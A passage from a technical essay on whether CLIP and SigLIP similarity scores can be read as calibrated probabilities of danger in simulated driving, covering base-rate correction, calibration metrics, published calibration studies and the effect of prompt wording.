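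$$\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\tau}=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+\Gamma$$

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information, and Γ is a constant that the loss leaves open.

*Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the loss runs only from image to text, the best scores can contain a different arbitrary offset for every image, because adding the same amount to all of one image's scores doesn't change which caption scores highest. CLIP's loss also has a text-to-image term, which rules out such offsets because they would affect the choice among images for a given caption.

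Li and colleagues also prove that a model with a nearly optimal loss ranks the captions for one image nearly optimally, but a danger score has to rank frames for one prompt. The guarantee is also loose. If the ordinary contrastive loss is 0.1 above its minimum, their AUC-like measure may still be up to 0.45 below its best value.

Because of Γ, a single cosine can't be a probability even at the optimum. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) notes that InfoNCE in general learns the ratio only up to a multiplicative constant, so the result can't be used in a formula that needs the ratio itself. Γ remains in the rescaled cosine but cancels in a two-prompt softmax.

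Real models fall short of this ideal. Training may not find the best solution, and the cosine between two vectors may be unable to express all the ratios. Uesaka and colleagues show that if every similarity, after division by τ, is within Δ of its ideal value, the loss of a classifier built from the similarities changes by at most 2Δ. This bound is weak at τ = 0.01, where an error of 0.01 in a cosine makes Δ equal to 1. Errors of that size in opposite directions on two prompts turn a probability of 0.5 into 0.88.

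### The missing caption frequencies

Dividing by *p*(*y*) removes the effect of how common a caption is. Suppose that 1,000 images in a collection of one million captioned images show a car close to a barrier.

| | Crash caption | Driving caption |
|---|---|---|
| Images with this caption in the whole collection | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Expected among the 1,000 barrier images by chance | 2 | 200 |
| Found among the 1,000 barrier images | 20 | 400 |
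| Ratio | 10 | 2 |

An ideal CLIP would give the crash caption a two-prompt softmax score of 10/(10 + 2), or 83%. But of the 420 barrier images that have one of these captions, only 20 have the crash caption, which is about 5%. The softmax has made no error here. In general, its value at the optimum is

$$\frac{p(x\mid y_1)}{p(x\mid y_1)+p(x\mid y_2)}$$

and this is Bayes' rule with a prior of one half, the prior being the probability before anyone looks at the image. The score says how likely the crash caption would be if the two captions were equally common. At τ = 0.01, it takes a cosine difference of just 0.016 to produce the 83%.

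Pooling several danger prompts changes this prior. With four danger prompts and one safe prompt, an image that fits all five equally well gets an 80% danger score, which is the implied prior for danger.

Uesaka and colleagues describe a near-optimal classifier that restores the label frequencies by adding to each label's score the logarithm of how often that label's captions occur. Ordinary zero-shot classification omits this term. Omitting it does little harm on a test set with equal numbers of each label, because a uniform prior is then correct.

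Real CLIP models don't have exactly this uniform prior. If they did, one could correct for it. *OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that labels common in the pretraining data tend to get inflated scores. On a pet dataset with equal numbers of every breed, two CLIP models made biased predictions for Abyssinian and Persian cats. So the caption frequencies don't cancel completely in practice, and nobody knows how much they still affect the scores for a pair of driving prompts.

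### What SigLIP's sigmoid adds

SigLIP, a model from Google DeepMind, seems to avoid the problem because it scores each image–caption pair separately, without competing prompts. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained it to predict whether a caption came with an image, rather than to choose among captions. The output is σ(*t* cos + *b*), where training sets both *t* and *b*. The *b* term fixes the overall level that CLIP's loss leaves open.

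This output really is a probability, at least for an ideal model, but it depends on the make-up of the training batches. A batch of *B* images and *B* captions contains *B* true pairs and *B*² − *B* false ones, so the odds of a true pair before looking are 1 to *B* − 1. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{match})}{1-P(\text{match})}=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\times\frac{1}{B-1}$$

A batch of 16,384 images has about 268 million false pairs, and only 1 pair in 16,384 is true. Zhai and colleagues started *b* at −10 so that training would begin close to this prior, and σ(−10) is about 1 in 22,000.

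In one experiment they left out false pairs until there were only 1.6 for each true pair. As the formula predicts, *b* and the scores rose overall. Here is what an ideal model would output for the same two image–caption pairs under different training set-ups:

| Pair occurs together | 1.6 false pairs per true pair | Batch of 16,384 | Batch of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as often as by chance | 98% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
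| 10,000 times as often as by chance | 99.98% | 38% | 23% |

Every row has the same images and captions. Someone who used the output as a danger score would get 98% or 0.3% depending on how many wrong captions the engineers used in training.

Training also counts a pair as "false" whenever its caption came from another picture, even if the caption is true of both. The caption "an image" is true of every picture, so it occurs with each one at about the chance rate. The ratio of its actual rate to the chance rate is therefore about 1, and an ideal SigLIP trained in batches of 16,384 would give it a match probability of about 1 in 16,384.

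Many users never see this output, because zero-shot classification with SigLIP typically applies a softmax over the candidate labels, as *BiCLIP* (2026) notes. The softmax cancels *b* and restores the uniform prior.

### From captions to collisions

A theorem by Li and colleagues, following earlier work, seems to guarantee true probabilities. It covers a version of zero-shot classification that multiplies the caption frequencies back in. The average error in this version's label probabilities, measured as a KL divergence, is no larger than the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum, so a perfectly trained model would have no error.

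The theorem assumes that once we know the caption, the image gives no further information about the label. This is reasonable for dogs, because we know from the caption "a photo of a poodle" that the picture shows a dog. It is a bad assumption for collisions, because "a racing car on a bend" is a good caption for both a frame from an uneventful lap and a frame half a second before a crash. A warning depends on the car's angle and its distance to the barrier, which are in the picture but not in the caption.

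The picture also leaves out some of what decides the outcome. A frame can look much the same whether the car is travelling at 20 or 200 kilometres per hour. The same scene can be safe if the driver is about to brake and dangerous otherwise. A caption can fit both cases equally well, so a model trained to match images with captions need not distinguish them.

Restoring the caption frequencies would not supply the right base rate (the share of cases that are dangerous) either, because they reflect what people put on the internet. People probably publish pictures of crashes because crashes are unusual, and few caption an ordinary stretch of road as free of accidents. The frequency of "about to crash" in photo captions is therefore a very poor guide to how often a simulated car is about to crash.

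Contrastive training can produce scores about what happens next if its training pairs include later states. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) pairs a state and an action with a state that comes later under the same policy. The ideal score then compares how likely a future state is after this action with how common that state is overall. With InfoNCE, the best score again contains an arbitrary offset, here one for each state and action, so the action with the highest score may not be the one most likely to lead to the desired state. The method adds a penalty to reduce this effect. CLIP's training data doesn't pair present states with later ones, since a caption usually comes with a single picture and no record of the next two seconds.

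### Correcting for how rare danger is

Let us put those objections aside and grant that a score of 0.88 is the right answer in a world where half of all frames are dangerous. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard formula for moving such a score to a world with a different base rate. One of their examples is a classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people and then used on a population where few people are sick. With two classes, the formula is simplest in odds:

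$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\text{new base-rate odds}}{\text{old base-rate odds}}$$

A score of 0.88 has odds of 0.88/0.12, or 7.33, at the old base rate of 50%. If 1% of frames are dangerous instead, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/99. The score's odds become 7.33/99 = 0.074, which is a probability of 0.074/1.074, or about 7%. A base rate of 1% is realistic, since about 1% of the frames in one sample from Tetteh and Fleming's race track involved contact.

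The correction subtracts log 99, or 4.6, from the log-odds. At τ = 0.01, that equals a cosine difference of 0.046. Danger would be more likely than not only if the danger prompt's cosine exceeded the safe prompt's by more than 0.046, about three and a half times the standard deviation of the danger cosines on the race track.

The same arithmetic applies to alarms. At a base rate of 1%, 10,000 frames include 100 dangerous ones and 9,900 safe ones. A detector that catches 80% of the dangerous frames and raises a false alarm on 30% of the safe ones would raise 80 correct alarms and 2,970 false ones. Only 80 of its 3,050 alarms, or 2.6%, would be right.

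| Base rate | Corrected value of a 0.88 score | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 73% |
| 10% | 45% | 23% |
| 1% | 7% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

If 1% of frames are dangerous and the detector still catches 80% of them, it would have to cut its false alarms from 30% of safe frames to about 0.8% for half of its alarms to be correct.

The detector is still useful. A frame with an alarm is about nine times as likely to be dangerous as one without, and its 2.6% chance of danger is enough to justify a stop under the 1% threshold from the earlier example. But counting every alarm as a dangerous step causes problems. In a 1,000-step episode with 10 dangerous steps, the count would be about 305. A budget of 25 steps would be impossible to meet, and 97% of the penalties would be for safe driving.

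Prior correction, like a change of temperature, doesn't change the order of the frames, so it can't improve the AUC. It also requires the base rate where the score is used and the prior already built into the score, neither of which a zero-shot user has.

### Judging a score when danger is rare

A base rate of 1% also makes a low ECE easy to achieve. A model that answers 1% for every frame has an ECE of zero, as does any model that always answers the base rate, but it is useless for telling dangerous frames from safe ones. Even a model that answers 0% for every frame has an ECE of only 0.01.

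A useful alarm can be badly overconfident and still have a low expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose it gives 200 of the 10,000 frames a score of 0.90, and 51 of them are dangerous. It gives the other 9,800 a score of 0.005, and 49 of them are dangerous, which matches the score exactly. The true share of danger among the 200 high-scoring frames is 0.255, so their scores are too high by 0.645. But these frames are only 2% of the total, so the ECE is only 0.013, which most people would call excellent calibration. Reporting calibration separately for the high-scoring frames would reveal the problem.

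The AUC also doesn't show how often alarms are right. The overconfident alarm catches 51% of dangerous frames and raises false alarms on 1.5% of safe ones, while the earlier detector catches 80% and raises false alarms on 30%. Both have an AUC of 0.75, yet 25.5% of the overconfident alarm's warnings are right, compared with 2.6% of the earlier detector's. The gap is this large because 99% of frames are safe, so a few extra points in the false-alarm rate add more false alarms than there are dangerous frames.

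Average precision does separate the two. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of dangers that trigger an alarm. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each step as the alarm threshold is lowered, weighted by the recall that step adds. It is 0.51 × 0.255 + 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.135 for the overconfident alarm and 0.8 × 0.026 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.023 for the earlier detector.

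Readers need the base rate to interpret these numbers. A random ranking's precision equals the base rate on average at every threshold, so its average precision is about 0.01 here and would be about 0.5 on a balanced test set. An average precision of 0.135 is more than 13 times chance in our example, but it would be far below chance on balanced data.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, takes both calibration and discrimination into account. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with danger counted as 1 and safety as 0, so lower is better. If we group frames with the same score, it splits into three parts:

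$$\text{Brier}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-o_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(o_k-\bar o)^2+\bar o(1-\bar o)$$

Here *n*<sub>k</sub> of the *n* frames have score *p*<sub>k</sub>, *o*<sub>k</sub> is the share of those frames that are dangerous, and ō is the base rate. The first part measures miscalibration. The second is the resolution, which measures how far the shares *o*<sub>k</sub> are from the base rate, and higher resolution is better. The last part depends only on the base rate, so no detector can change it.

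| Score | ECE | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every frame | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Alarm with 0.90 on 200 frames | 0.013 | 0.0083 | 0.0012 | 0.0170 |
| The same alarm with 0.255 instead of 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0087 |

By this measure, the overconfident alarm is worse than a constant score that uses no information about the road. Changing the alarm's score from 0.90 to 0.255 makes it better than the constant, although it still flags the same 200 frames. It improves on the constant by only about 12%, because it still misses half of the dangers and three out of four of its alerts are false. A score of 0.63 on every frame, which is roughly what the rescaled cosine gave on the race track, would have a Brier score of about 0.39.

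All of these measures need labelled examples of danger, which are scarce at a base rate of 1%. A random sample of 1,000 frames contains about 10 dangerous ones, with a standard error of about 3. Consecutive frames from one crash look almost alike, so a driving recording holds even less information than a random sample of the same size.

### Estimating the base rate without labels

Saerens and colleagues also give a method for when the new base rate is unknown. It uses the old base rate as a first estimate, corrects every score with the formula above, and averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate. It then corrects the original scores again using the new estimate, and repeats these steps until the estimate barely changes.

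They tested it on artificial data with a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up 20% of the test cases, the estimate was 21.4%. When it made up 10%, the estimate was 14.7%, and correcting the scores with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true base rate. But both estimates were too close to 50%, and no test used a base rate below 10%. At a true base rate of 1%, the same error of 4.7 percentage points would make danger look nearly six times as common as it is.

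The method assumes that the original scores are reasonably good probabilities, that each class looks the same as it did in training, and that there are enough new cases. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) shows that the method can still find the true base rate when the mix of images within each class changes, provided the ratio of each image's probability among dangerous cases to its probability among safe ones stays the same.

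The first assumption is the problem for CLIP. The prompt margin was positive on every frame that Tetteh and Fleming sampled from their evaluation videos, so a two-prompt softmax built from those averages would always give danger a score below 0.5. Under a 50/50 prior, every frame would count as evidence for safety, and the method of Saerens and colleagues would converge to a base rate of zero, however many frames were dangerous. The rescaled cosines from the race track were never below 0.5, so with them the same method would converge to 100%.

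Later tests support the worry about uncalibrated scores. Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A critical reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm for posterior probability adjustment*, found that the method helped only when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated. Otherwise it often failed to converge and made the probabilities worse. A danger score meets the first condition because it has only two classes, but zero-shot scores may not be calibrated.

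*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows that if the classifier systematically favours one class, the old base rate should be its average predicted probability on the old data instead of the actual share of labels. Otherwise, the method adjusts the base rate even when nothing has changed. A danger prompt has no old dataset on which to compute either number.

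*OTTER* instead uses an estimate of the label frequencies, supplied by the user. It labels a whole batch of images at once, using the assignment that best agrees with the model's scores while matching those frequencies. Shin and colleagues give an example with two images, one from each class, which the model scores at 0.6 and 0.9 for the second class. Ordinary classification puts both in the second class. Because the frequencies require one image in each class, *OTTER* moves the image scored at 0.6 to the first class, which is correct. Given the right frequencies, the method raised accuracy on image datasets by 4.8% on average.

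With two labels, this means sorting the frames by score and calling the top 1% dangerous. It uses only the order of the scores, which helps when their sizes are unreliable. But it produces labels rather than probabilities, and the user has to know the base rate already.

Shin and colleagues also give a theorem that *OTTER* produces the best possible labels when only the label frequencies have changed, provided it has the true frequencies and a model calibrated on its source data. As stated, the theorem seems to need a further condition, that the best possible labels have the same frequencies as the true ones. In the example of the overconfident alarm, no group of frames is more than 25.5% dangerous, so the most accurate choice is to call every frame safe, which makes 100 errors. *OTTER* would call 100 frames dangerous and be right about 25 or 26 of them, making about 149 errors in all. The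 theorem's conclusion is plausible for cats and dogs, which a good model can usually tell apart, but not for rare events that no one can predict with confidence.

A more recent method, DRC, needs no estimate from the user. Seol, Shin and colleagues describe it in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (2026). They average CLIP's predictions over unlabelled images, giving more weight to confident predictions, and treat the result as CLIP's built-in preference for each label. They then subtract the logarithm of that preference from the label's score. On ten image datasets, this correction alone raised average accuracy from 64.6% to 68.4%.

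For danger, this correction makes accurate probabilities wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives every frame a 1% chance of danger. DRC would average the predictions to get 1% for danger and 99% for safety, then remove the difference by multiplying the odds of danger by 99, which turns 1% into 50%. In terms of the formula of Saerens and colleagues, DRC uses the average prediction as the old base rate and assumes that all labels are equally common in the new data. That may be a good guess for many image benchmarks, but it ignores the fact that most driving is safe. Seol and colleagues measure only accuracy, so their results can't show what happens to the probabilities.

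### A base rate that changes during training

In reinforcement learning, the base rate of danger depends on the policy. A beginner hits barriers often, and a good driver rarely does. If training reduces the share of dangerous frames from 10% to 0.1%, a score of 0.88 should correspond to a 45% probability of danger at the start and 0.7% at the end. By then, a score calibrated on the beginner's frames would overstate the probability of danger by a factor of about 60, even if neither CLIP nor the prompts had changed.

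Updating the base rate would fix this only if the remaining dangers looked like the earlier ones, which training makes unlikely. A policy trained on a danger score learns to avoid the dangers that score high but not those that score low, so the dangerous frames that remain should tend to score lower as training goes on. The prior-correction formula assumes that this doesn't happen.

The base rate is easy to measure, at least in a simulator, because the program records every contact. An epoch of 20,000 steps, the length Tetteh and Fleming used, contains about 200 contact frames at a base rate of 1%. At 0.1% it contains about 20, and these might all come from one or two crashes.

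## How well calibrated is CLIP on ordinary image classification?

Researchers disagree about whether zero-shot CLIP is well calibrated, and both sides have measurements to support their view. The measurements come from object recognition, where labelled photographs are plentiful. Nearly all are of top-label expected calibration error (ECE), which covers only the model's confidence in its first-choice label.

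### Where the two claims come from

The claim that CLIP is well calibrated goes back to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), which compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. CLIP was the only family not trained on ImageNet's labelled images, and Minderer and colleagues found it "well-calibrated given its accuracy". This finding compares CLIP with other classifiers of similar accuracy, so it doesn't establish how large CLIP's calibration errors are.

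That comparison used OpenAI's own CLIP models. Other groups have since used the same method to train models on public data such as LAION, a collection of image–text pairs from the web. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 51 zero-shot and 32 fine-tuned CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers. It tested them on ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, including sketches, artworks and photographs chosen to be difficult. The CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than the ImageNet classifiers, and those trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION were much worse calibrated.

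Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) extended the comparison to 84 zero-shot models in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*. Here are some of their averages over the ImageNet-based test sets. ViT-B/16 is a medium image encoder and ViT-L/14 is a large one. The last column shows the error after fitting a single temperature on labelled ImageNet images.

| Encoder | Training data | Accuracy | ECE as released | ECE after fitting |
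|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 59% | 5% | 6% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 61% | 13% | 5% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool-L | 43% | 6% | 7% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 68% | 17% | 6% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 72% | 11% | 4% |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool-XL | 72% | 3% | 4% |

The last two models have the same architecture and accuracy, but one has almost four times the calibration error of the other. After fitting, all six models have calibration errors between 4% and 7%. Most of the LAION models' extra error therefore came from how extreme their confidences were overall, which adjusting a single number could correct.

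Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, found that two CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, one of them a ViT-B/16, were overconfident on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R, a set of artworks, cartoons and sculptures. On ImageNet-R, the CLIP models were more accurate than classifiers trained with labels but worse calibrated. Vishniakov and colleagues think their results differ from those of Minderer and colleagues because the earlier study used OpenAI's models, and the table supports this explanation.

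It is less clear which property of the training data matters. CommonPool and LAION both draw on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, so "web data" is too broad an explanation. Different teams also trained the models, which may differ in more than their data. Minderer and colleagues tested the amount of data in a more controlled way, with a family of supervised classifiers. One model's ECE after temperature scaling stayed at about 1.8% when the pretraining set grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images. But all of those classifiers, unlike zero-shot CLIP, had a final round of training on ImageNet, which could have evened out earlier differences.

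The two claims mostly describe different models, and they also use different standards for good calibration. A model can be well calibrated for its accuracy, or well calibrated after temperature fitting, and still have a calibration error of 13 points as released. For example, *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) treats CLIP "as it is regularly used" as miscalibrated and then corrects it. The figures also depend on the test images and the prompts.

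Differences of about a percentage point between papers don't mean much, because ECE depends on how researchers group the predictions. Minderer and colleagues used 100 groups, while Vishniakov and colleagues used 15. In one set of supervised models, changing the number of groups reversed the relationship between accuracy and ECE. The gap between 5% and 13% is too large to be explained by grouping.

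### The picture in 2026

*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.0% for zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The average ECE is 5.0% on four shifted versions of ImageNet, ranging from 3.1% on a newly collected test set to 8.3% on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs selected because a different classifier misclassified them. The average is 4.3% across ImageNet and ten other datasets, with the largest errors on textures (8.2%) and satellite images (7.2%).

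These ECEs are good for a model that has seen no labelled examples of the tasks, but ECE does not measure how often the model is right. On a dataset of aircraft types, CLIP gets only 24% of the labels right and has an ECE of 5.4%. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, it gets 93% right and has a similar ECE of 5.1%, though here the error comes from too little confidence.

**Test-time adaptation** methods adjust the model while it is in use, using only unlabelled images. Jiang and colleagues tested five of them. TPT, which tunes the prompt for each test image, raised average accuracy on the four shifted sets from 57% to 60% and the ECE from 5.0% to 12.1%. TPS, which shifts the vectors that represent the labels, raised accuracy to 63% and the ECE to 28.5%.

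Much of the loss of calibration occurs on images whose predicted label doesn't change. On ImageNet-A, TPS kept the same label for 66% of images. Its accuracy on these images therefore didn't change, but its average confidence rose by 30 points and its ECE by 20. Across all of ImageNet-A, TPS had an accuracy of 58% and an ECE of 34%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence must have been about 93%.

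Raising CLIP's confidence can improve its calibration. On Caltech101, where CLIP had been too cautious, a method called DPE cut the ECE from 5.1% to 1.7%. But the method can't determine from an unlabelled image whether CLIP is too cautious or too confident.

**Prompt tuning.** Here the adaptation uses labels. The method replaces the hand-written words around a class name with vectors that it learns from a few labelled images, and researchers then test it both on the classes it learned from and on classes it never saw. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, used 16 images per class and averaged over 11 datasets:

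| Method | ECE on seen classes | ECE on unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| CoOp | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| MaPLe | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| KgCoOp | 6.0% | 3.7% |

Their reliability diagrams show that tuned models tend to be underconfident on the classes they trained on and overconfident on new ones. *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern. The table includes exceptions. MaPLe was slightly better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on seen classes, and KgCoOp, which keeps the learned text vectors close to the hand-written ones, was better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on unseen classes.

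CoOp was badly calibrated on unseen aircraft types, with an accuracy of 25% and an ECE of 30%. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 55%.

Ahamed and colleagues explain the pattern with the angles between text vectors. Tuning pushes the vectors of the seen classes together, which makes it harder for one to win clearly, and it moves the vectors of unseen classes away from where CLIP's original training put them. For the first effect they give a bound. If θ is the angle between the text vectors of classes *j* and *k*, then

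$$\left|\log\frac{p_j}{p_k}\right|\le\frac{2\sin(\theta/2)}{\tau}$$

At τ = 0.01 this limit is very loose. It prevents one class from being nine times as likely as the other only when their text vectors are within about 1.3 degrees of each other. Crowding could still lower confidence at much wider angles, because the log-odds shrink in proportion to the distance between the text vectors if the image's direction relative to them stays the same. But the limit alone doesn't show that crowding is why tuned models are underconfident.

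### SigLIP and adversarial images

Tang and Jacob (2025) argue in *Language as a Label* that SigLIP gives flatter scores when people use it to choose among labels, because its training objective scores each image–text pair separately. They conclude that a single temperature corrects SigLIP's calibration less well than CLIP's. Their experiment is weak evidence for this. On 285 photographs of people sitting, standing, and walking or running, SigLIP classified 36.5% correctly with the simplest prompts, where guessing would give about 33%. A model that can't tell the postures apart ought to have flat scores however it was trained.

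The larger comparison by Tu and colleagues doesn't support the argument. A large SigLIP model had an ECE of 7% as released and 4% after fitting a temperature, against 6% and 5% for a CLIP model of similar size. Tu and colleagues rate SigLIP as weak on calibration in their summary table but praise its low calibration error in their text, though the two models' numbers hardly differ. In theory there shouldn't be much difference either, because an ideal SigLIP and an ideal CLIP give the same probabilities after a softmax over the labels. The outlier was ViTamin, another image–text model. It was the most accurate of the large models, at 79%, but its ECE was 21%, and still 17% after temperature scaling.

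Deliberately altered images are a more serious problem. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) changed each colour value in an image by at most 1/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice, and chose the changes to make CLIP fail. Average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 64% to a few per cent at most. On several datasets, CLIP's confidence was also higher than it had been on the unaltered images, presumably because the attack keeps raising a wrong label's score after that score is already the highest.

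A driving policy can't edit pixels, so this result doesn't transfer directly to training in a simulator. But it does show that low uncertainty doesn't always mean CLIP has recognized what is in an image.

### What a top-label ECE leaves out

Suppose that CLIP's top-label ECE on driving frames were exactly zero. Its danger score could still be badly wrong.

Imagine a detector that gives every frame a danger score of either 0.8 or 0.2. It gives the higher score to 80% of dangerous frames and 20% of safe ones. Here is how it does on 10,000 frames, first with equal numbers of dangerous and safe frames and then with danger in 1% of them:

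| | 50% dangerous | 1% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Frames scored 0.8 | 5,000 | 2,060 |
| Dangerous frames among them | 4,000 (80%) | 80 (3.9%) |
| Frames scored 0.2 | 5,000 | 7,940 |
| Dangerous frames among them | 1,000 (20%) | 20 (0.25%) |
| Frames labelled correctly | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Top-label ECE | 0 | 0 |
| ECE of the danger score | 0 | 31% |

The top label is "dangerous" for frames scored 0.8 and "safe" for frames scored 0.2, so its confidence is always 80%. It is right 80% of the time in both columns. Top-label ECE pools the two kinds of answer, so in the second column the many slightly underconfident "safe" answers exactly cancel the badly overconfident "dangerous" ones. In that column, a frame with a danger score of 0.8 has a 3.9% risk of being dangerous.

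Minderer and colleagues define a stricter condition, that every label's probability match its frequency, and describe the top-label version as weaker but more practical. The top-label version is a sensible simplification for ImageNet, where no label matters more than the others. With two labels, the strict condition means that the danger score is calibrated.

CLIP could also have an ECE of 2% and still give useless probabilities for the particular class you care about. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, with 50 of each class. Even if CLIP were completely confident and completely wrong on all 50 images of one class, they would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the ECE.

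The number of labels affects the confidences too. If one prompt's cosine similarity is 0.02 higher than every other prompt's, then at τ = 0.01 its probability is 88% with one other prompt, 45% with nine, and 0.7% with 999. A temperature that suits a long list of objects may therefore not suit a choice between "safe" and "about to crash". The same temperature worked tolerably across the datasets that Jiang and colleagues used, but these ranged from ten kinds of satellite image to ImageNet's thousand classes, and none had only two labels.

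The right quantity would also be hard to measure, because few frames get high danger scores. If 20 independent frames each had a score of 0.5 and the score were perfectly calibrated, the observed share of dangerous frames would still typically differ from 50% by about 11 points by chance. This noise adds to the measured ECE, so a small test can make a well-calibrated score look miscalibrated. The pooling in the table above can have the opposite effect and hide real miscalibration.

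### From objects to hazards

None of the datasets in these studies labels scenes as dangerous or safe, so the studies don't measure ECE for a CLIP danger score on road frames. The nearest direct evidence is Tetteh and Fleming's race-track data, where the contact rates were far below the danger scores. A two-prompt softmax over the average similarities would have labeled every frame they sampled from their evaluation videos "safe". If about 1% of frames involve contact, those labels would be about 99% accurate, and a top-label test would miss the fact that the classifier never gave a warning.

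Two-label tasks from other fields suggest that the task matters more than the number of labels. Lu and colleagues tested a CLIP model on PCAM, a medical dataset in which half of the tissue images contain tumour cells, and it got 52% right, barely better than chance. Tang and Jacob found that a CLIP model could tell sitting from walking or running in 91% of photographs, but accuracy fell to 71% when they added standing as a third option.

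Tang and Jacob point out that a word like "walking" describes movement, which a single photograph shows only indirectly. "About to crash" is harder still because it describes something that hasn't happened yet. Calibration on photographs of dogs and aeroplanes, which are directly visible, is therefore weak evidence about calibration on descriptions like these.

The look of simulator frames may matter less. CLIP's ECE was only 3.5% on the cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet-R, so an artificial style alone doesn't ruin its calibration. Its calibration was worse on satellite images and textures, and the results don't show which of these image types a rendered race track most resembles.

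More basically, all of this evidence concerns probabilities from a softmax over labels. The two-prompt softmax and the pooled version at least belong to the same family. A rescaled cosine does not, and neither does a sigmoid with its steepness and centre set from unlabelled frames, so CLIP's 5% calibration error on shifted ImageNet sets is not evidence of how well calibrated those two scores are.

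The findings that carry over to driving mostly concern changing the model. Two CLIP models with the same architecture and accuracy can have very different confidences, so anyone who swaps one for another in a driving system should expect to recheck the danger scores, even if the code and prompts stay the same. Adapting a model on unlabelled data is also risky. The sharpening that Jiang and colleagues found came from how the adaptation methods treat confidence, and I see no reason why it wouldn't also happen on driving frames. Higher accuracy on hazard labels would not be evidence that the probabilities had improved.

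Prompt tuning raises a similar concern. Someone could tune CLIP on labelled frames of cars hitting barriers and then rely on it to recognise a pedestrian stepping into the road. If hazards behave like object classes, the model would tend to be overconfident about kinds of hazard that weren't labelled for tuning.

A small improvement in ECE matters little if the model gets worse at telling cases apart. Minderer and colleagues compared two supervised classifiers in a setting where the system could pass an image to a person for a fixed penalty. One classifier had an error rate 8 points lower than the other but an ECE 0.9 points higher. The more accurate classifier had the lower total penalty unless the system passed on more than 70% of the images. The same should hold for a car that sends doubtful frames to a slower, more careful check. A point or two of calibration error should make little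 difference until the car's score can separate dangerous frames from safe ones.

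## How much does the wording of the prompts change the number?

Two prompts can give CLIP about the same accuracy but quite different confidences. *C-TPT* (Yoon et al., 2024) tested 320 hand-written prompt templates, such as "a sketch of a ..." and "a photo of my ...", with the label filling the gap, on 11 image datasets. Among prompts whose accuracy fell within the same one-point range, the expected calibration error (ECE) varied noticeably.

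Picking the most accurate prompt doesn't solve this. Here are two ordinary templates on three of the datasets, with a CLIP model that uses ResNet-50, an older type of image encoder:

| Dataset | "a photo of a": accuracy | ECE | "an example of": accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 55.7% | 4.7% | 55.8% | 4.8% |
| Pets | 83.8% | 5.9% | 75.7% | 2.5% |
| Caltech101 | 85.8% | 4.3% | 80.3% | 7.9% |

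On cars, the wording hardly matters. On pets, "an example of" lowers accuracy by 8 points but more than halves the expected calibration error (ECE). On Caltech101, it makes both worse.

### Why some wordings give flatter scores

Yoon and colleagues explain the differences by how far apart a template puts the text vectors of the labels. For *N* labels with text vectors **t**<sub>i</sub> and an average vector **t̄**, they measure

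$$\text{spread}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \bar{\mathbf t}-\mathbf t_i\rVert$$

From 80 of the prompts, the analysis used only those within 3 points of the best accuracy on each dataset. Among these, wider spread went with lower expected calibration error (ECE), with an average correlation of −0.70 for the ResNet-50 model and −0.76 for ViT-B/16.

Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues (2025), in *A-TPT*, argue that the angles between the text vectors matter more than their distance from the average. They list five templates for Caltech101, again with ResNet-50:

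| Template | Accuracy | ECE | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a ..." | 83.2% | 5.7% | 0.643 |
| "this is a photo of ..." | 82.4% | 6.2% | 0.622 |
| "a toy ..." | 82.8% | 6.7% | 0.600 |
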